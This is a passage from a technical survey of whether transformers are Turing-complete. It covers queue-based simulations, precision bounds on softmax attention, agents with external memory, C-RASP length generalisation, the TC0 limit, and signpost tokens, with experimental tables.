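In Li and Wang's queue simulation, the window covers the entire queue, including the newest token, which holds the machine's state. Here the transformer sees only the two oldest tokens, so the state and the tape head's position must circulate through the queue with the tape symbols.

Moving the head left is easy because when the cell to its left reaches the front of the queue, the head's cell is right behind it and the transformer can read both. The transformer writes the left cell back with the head's marker attached, then removes the marker from the head's old cell when that cell reaches the front. The move takes 2n steps for a queue of n tokens.

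Moving right is much harder, because when the cell to the right of the head reaches the front of the queue, the head's cell has already left it. The construction by Schuurmans and colleagues sends two marks leftwards round the ring. The fast mark moves one cell on each pass through the queue, and the slow mark moves one cell each time the fast one completes a circle. The slow mark goes almost all the way round to reach the cell to the right of the head. The head's cell is now at the front of the queue with the mark behind it, and the transformer starts a last signal that fixes the head in its new place. The move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. With 1,000 tokens in the queue, that is about 998 million steps, compared with 2,000 for a move to the left.

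A queue that gains and loses one token per step can never grow, which limits it to linear space. Schuurmans and colleagues remove this limit by letting the transformer write two tokens, a blank cell and a new end marker, only when the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape. The system can then simulate every Turing machine. Cui and colleagues sketch a version that outputs only one token per call. The manager calls the transformer twice on the same two cells and adds a control token that selects the first or the second output.

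Schuurmans and colleagues also tested a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into 2,027 rules for the queue, only 16 of which write two symbols. They put all the rules into a prompt and tested them one by one, using greedy decoding and fixed random seeds. The model applied every rule correctly. Together with a program that stores the queue, it can therefore run any computation, as long as the model keeps responding in the same way.

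The experiment is direct evidence about one fixed, trained model, but the model serves only as a lookup table. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model, which uses a table to predict the next token from the previous three, could take its place. The system's power comes from the queue. This supports Cui and colleagues' view that context management matters more here than the transformer does.

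### How much one token can change the output

Another approach is to let the transformer see the whole text, however long, and keep everything else fixed. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this case for softmax transformers with rotary position embeddings, which encode a position as a set of angles.

If the network rounds all its calculations to a fixed number of digits, it can't solve problems whose answer changes with each added repetition of a block in the input. Arithmetic is an example, because each extra 1 in 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes the sum. As the text gets longer, the rounded angles start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Li and Wang's theorem also uses constant precision but doesn't conflict with this result, because their decoder has hard attention and positional encodings that depend on the space bound.

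Exact numbers don't entirely solve the problem. Suppose that all attention scores lie between −B and B. Softmax then gives each of j visible tokens a weight of at most

e^B / (j · e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / j

Changing one input token therefore changes the average at position j by an amount of order 1/j. In the second layer, position n averages over all these slightly changed vectors with weights of order 1/n, which gives a change of order

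(1/n) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≈ ln n / n

Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. For a network with L layers, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token before the last position changes the output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network but not on the text. They also construct networks that reach this bound up to a constant factor, so it can't be improved in general.

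The bound matters if the correct token must always lead the others by some fixed margin. Two long sums that differ in one digit have different answers, so the model's outputs must differ at some token. Just before the first such token, the two texts differ only in that one digit, so the scores for the next token are almost equal. The two runs need different tokens to win, and with nearly equal scores these can't both lead by the margin. Therefore, no fixed transformer of this kind can do arithmetic on inputs of every length with a fixed margin.

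How soon this happens depends strongly on depth. With two layers, the bound falls by a factor of 500 as the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million. With 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n keeps rising until n reaches e³¹, or about 29 trillion tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't limit a model of that depth at any practical length.

Greedy decoding needs no margin, because it picks the option with the highest score however small its lead. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that the model has zero probability of answering correctly on every input of every length. The proof assumes that training produces weights with a continuous probability distribution and that the model may solve each problem in only a limited number of ways. Real training stores weights in a finite number of bits, so the distribution is never continuous, and being right on all inputs is a very strict standard. Whether exact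 softmax transformers are Turing-complete without such conditions remains open.

### Agents with a memory

Qiao and colleagues then add a memory outside the network, in the form of stored text. Their agent consists of this memory, two transformers of finite precision and a few simple tools that run in linear time. One transformer determines whether to continue, the other carries out the next step, and the tools read from and write to the memory. Such an agent can imitate any Turing machine at one step per cycle. The networks' size and precision depend on the machine's states and symbols but not on the input, and the tools are the same for all machines. A single transformer can play both roles if the prompt indicates which one to perform.

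One experiment tested the benefit of a memory by giving three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. In one condition, the model had to answer in a single response but could write out its reasoning. In the other, the model acted as an agent that repeatedly chose an operator and computed the result, while a tool put the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions the agent was sometimes less accurate, because one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

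| GLM-4.5-Air | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or badly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |

These results show that splitting up a calculation helps, but expressions with 30 operators are too short to test theorems about unlimited length. The agent also calls the model many more times, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

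### Fixed weights and unlimited text

The objection that a proof uses a family of models applies more to some constructions than to others. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs a deeper network for longer runs, and Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma's needs position vectors that contain a new circuit for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for all inputs, and only the text and the number of digits grow, so it is unlike a family of circuits.

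An unlimited window is also the same kind of idealisation as an unlimited tape. A physical computer with fixed memory is strictly a finite automaton, yet Turing machines model its programs well. One objection is that a computer can be given more memory without changing the program, whereas a language model may stop working properly beyond the lengths it was trained on.

Another complaint is that most of the proofs build a separate network for every Turing machine, while people use one model for many tasks. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that a single transformer can compute every computable function if given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can have any length.

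The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes that contain only zeros and ones. Its instructions are to move one cell left or right, to write 0 or 1, to jump to another instruction if the current cell contains 0 (or 1), and to halt. A jump can cover any distance, but the vocabulary must be finite. The prompt therefore spells out the distance with one plus sign for each instruction forward, or one minus sign for each instruction back. A jump of three instructions forward if tape A has a 0 becomes

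A! + + + @

The vocabulary has 23 tokens. The decoder records each instruction it executes, including whether it jumped and how far, and can reconstruct the tapes and its place in the program from this record.

The input is given in the same form, as if the machine had just written it onto tape A. The machine encodes each input bit in two cells, with 10 for 0 and 11 for 1, so that 00 can stand for a blank. For an input bit of 0, the text contains the tokens for "left, left, write 1".

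A program for a two-tape Turing machine needs 27 instructions for each state except the halting state. The logarithmic slowdown mentioned earlier arises only for machines with more tapes, which must first be converted to two-tape machines. The construction still uses hard attention, a growing window and logarithmic precision, so Cui and colleagues count it among the families. The construction shows that universality doesn't require new weights for each task, but it doesn't cover models with a fixed window.

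### Where the two sides agree

Much of this dispute concerns the meaning of "Turing-complete transformer". Both sides can accept every row of the following table.

| System | What can grow | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window with summaries | Only the unread input | Regular languages at most |
| Fixed window, one token added per token removed | A stored text as long as the input | SPACE(n) |
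| Fixed window, sometimes two tokens added | The stored text | All decidable problems |
| Agent by Qiao and colleagues | The memory | All decidable problems |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | The visible text and the precision | All decidable problems |
| Li and Wang | The window, with its position codes | SPACE(s(n)) |

If nothing can grow, the system is a finite automaton. If the weights are fixed but some memory can grow, it can be as powerful as a Turing machine. The two sides disagree about whether the growing memory can be part of the transformer or must be a separate component. This makes little difference to measuring time and space, as long as a theorem's space measure includes the memory wherever it is.

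Whether a trained model can stay correct throughout a long computation is an empirical question. A definition can't settle it, and neither can a proof that suitable weights exist.

### Length generalisation and C-RASP

A model generalises in length if it learns a task from short examples and then solves longer ones. Researchers study this with C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe what softmax transformers can compute by counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add such counts, compare them and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. To determine whether ones are in the majority, for example, it needs only the comparison

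#[1] > #[0]

where #[1] is the number of ones up to the current position.

C-RASP is useful because a theorem by Huang and colleagues connects it with learning. They consider an idealised learner that chooses a transformer that handles all texts up to length n correctly, with a preference for simple networks. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then beyond some training length the learner always chooses a transformer that also works on longer texts. The theorem doesn't give that length, and real networks are trained by gradient descent, not by this idealised learner. In practice, though, trained transformers tend to generalise to longer texts on tasks that C-RASP can express and to fail on tasks it can't.

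### Counting instead of looking up

The Turing machine simulations described earlier must find the latest write to a particular cell, which C-RASP can't do. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* avoids the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which has states but, instead of a tape, a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines, though often much slower.

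The decoder writes one token for each transition of the machine. To find the value of a counter, it counts how often each transition occurs in the text, multiplies each count by the amount that transition adds to or subtracts from the counter, and sums the results, so the order of the transitions doesn't matter.

For instance, a machine can check whether the number of a's is even by repeatedly subtracting 2. The decoder writes the token *subtract* as long as

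#[a] − 2 · #[subtract] > 0

and writes *accept* when the difference is exactly 0. For four a's, it writes *subtract, subtract, accept*. For three, the difference goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the run ends without acceptance.

With this method, C-RASP programs with a chain of thought can recognise every language over a one-letter alphabet that a Turing machine can recognise. The same holds for larger alphabets if the order of the letters doesn't affect the answer. By the theorem on learning, the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on all these languages.

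If the order does matter, counting is not enough. For inputs of up to n symbols, a finite automaton with polynomially many states can simulate any C-RASP program with a chain of thought. An automaton that recognises palindromes needs exponentially many states to store the first half of the input, so no C-RASP program with a chain of thought can recognise them.

The proof restores full Turing power with a special relative position code. When the text has length j, the code selects position i if the i-th digit after the leftmost 0 in j's binary form is 1. On the input *aba*, the letter a has the pattern 101 because it appears in positions 1 and 3. The decoder writes filler tokens until the text has 21 tokens, since 21 is 10101 in binary and ends in 101 after the leftmost 0. It places a marker there, then continues to length 50, which is 110010 in binary, to match b's pattern, 010. The numbers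 21 and 50 together represent the whole input, and a counter machine can start from them.

For an input of 20 symbols, this encoding requires the decoder to write more than two million tokens before the actual computation begins.

The paper also tests the prediction on five number problems, including recognising primes and checking products. Small transformers were trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested on inputs of up to 300. The table gives the range of accuracies across the five problems.

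| Form of the numbers | Up to 100 symbols | 101–200 symbols | 201–300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary (5 as *aaaaa*) | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, with the relative position code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without it | 64–95% | 0.4% or less | 0% |

The results match the theory closely, at least for inputs up to three times as long as those in training.

### The TC0 limit

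*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter limit for decoders with a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings. If a C-RASP program solves a decision problem with a chain of thought, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain is. A long chain lets a decoder go far beyond TC0 in existence proofs, but not when this kind of length generalisation must be guaranteed.

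This is because the chain receives very little information about the input. Every count during the chain is the sum of a count over the input and a count over the chain. The rest of the run therefore depends on the input only through the values of a fixed number of counts at the last few input positions. For an input of length N, each count is at most N and takes about log N bits. Five counts on an input of 1,000 symbols have at most 1,001⁵ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. In general, the number of combinations is polynomial in N, so a circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a built-in table.

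If a problem isn't in TC0, the idealised learner must therefore keep failing on some longer inputs, however long its training examples become. Computer scientists believe that evaluating Boolean formulas and multiplying permutations of five items are outside TC0. Kraus and colleagues expect the same limit for rotary position embeddings.

### Signposts and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues also show how to overcome the limit by letting the vocabulary grow. Each tape cell gets its own token, called a signpost, as its address. Programs in an extended language, C*-RASP, can check whether two signposts match, so they can count the events for one cell separately from those for other cells.

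The remaining problem is to find the cell's latest value. Merrill and Sabharwal do this with a small penalty on older writes, while Kraus and colleagues record each change with its old and new value. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now contains 1. The decoder needs only these counts, not the order of the changes.

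With signposts and recorded changes, the idealised learner can generalise to longer inputs on the chains for any Turing machine. For a machine with k tapes that takes t steps on an input of length n, the chain has at most a constant multiple of k(t + n) tokens, which is far shorter than a chain based on a counter machine. The signposts in each training example start from a random number, so training also covers the signposts needed for longer inputs.

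The format also matters for problems inside TC0. The usual chain for parity writes the parity after each bit, so the decoder must look up the next bit by its position. A better chain requires only counting, because it alternates between *even* and *odd* until it has one more token than the input has ones. For 1101, the chain is *even, odd, even, odd*, and the last token is the answer.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 60. On parity, the counting format worked up to twice the training length, while the usual format failed. Signposts clearly improved the results for Boolean formulas. For permutations of five items, models with signposts generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and models that also recorded changes did better still. These results come from the best three runs in each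 case, so they show what is possible with each format but may overstate how reliably training succeeds.

Similar prompt formats, with plain numbers as signposts, helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The benefit generally grew with the length of the problem. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code listed each change, as in "node_b: 1 -> 0".

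### How all these theorems can be true

The positive and negative results use different assumptions about attention, positions and vocabulary.

| Result | Attention | Position information | Vocabulary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | None needed | Finite | Suitable weights exist for every Turing machine |
| Qiao and colleagues, exact numbers | Softmax with bounded scores | Rotary | Finite | No fixed margin on problems such as arithmetic |
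| *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, one letter | Softmax with scores multiplied by log n | None | Finite | The learner generalises on every language a Turing machine recognises |
| The same paper, any alphabet | As above | Special relative code | Finite | The same |
| Kraus and colleagues, limit | As above | None or standard | Finite | The learner generalises only within TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues, signposts | As above | None or standard | Unlimited | The learner generalises for every Turing machine |

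Multiplying the attention scores by log n lets them grow with the length of the text, so a single token can keep a large share of the attention. This removes the bound on the scores that Qiao and colleagues rely on. Their theorem on finite precision doesn't apply either, because *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* limits the number of bits in the weights but not in the calculations.

The theorem on one-letter alphabets is consistent with the TC0 limit, even though it covers undecidable languages. The circuits in the proof by Kraus and colleagues are non-uniform, unlike the TC0 circuits elsewhere in this comparison. A one-letter alphabet has only one input of each length, so non-uniform circuits can use a table with one answer per length, and that table need not be computable. Every language over a one-letter alphabet is therefore in non-uniform TC0.

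For larger alphabets, the two papers avoid the limit in different ways, each requiring something ordinary language models lack. One method uses a special relative position code, and according to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model with it. The other uses an unlimited supply of signposts, which is impossible in practice, but a model with a window of N tokens can hold at most N/2 symbols that each have a signpost, so N/2 signposts are enough.
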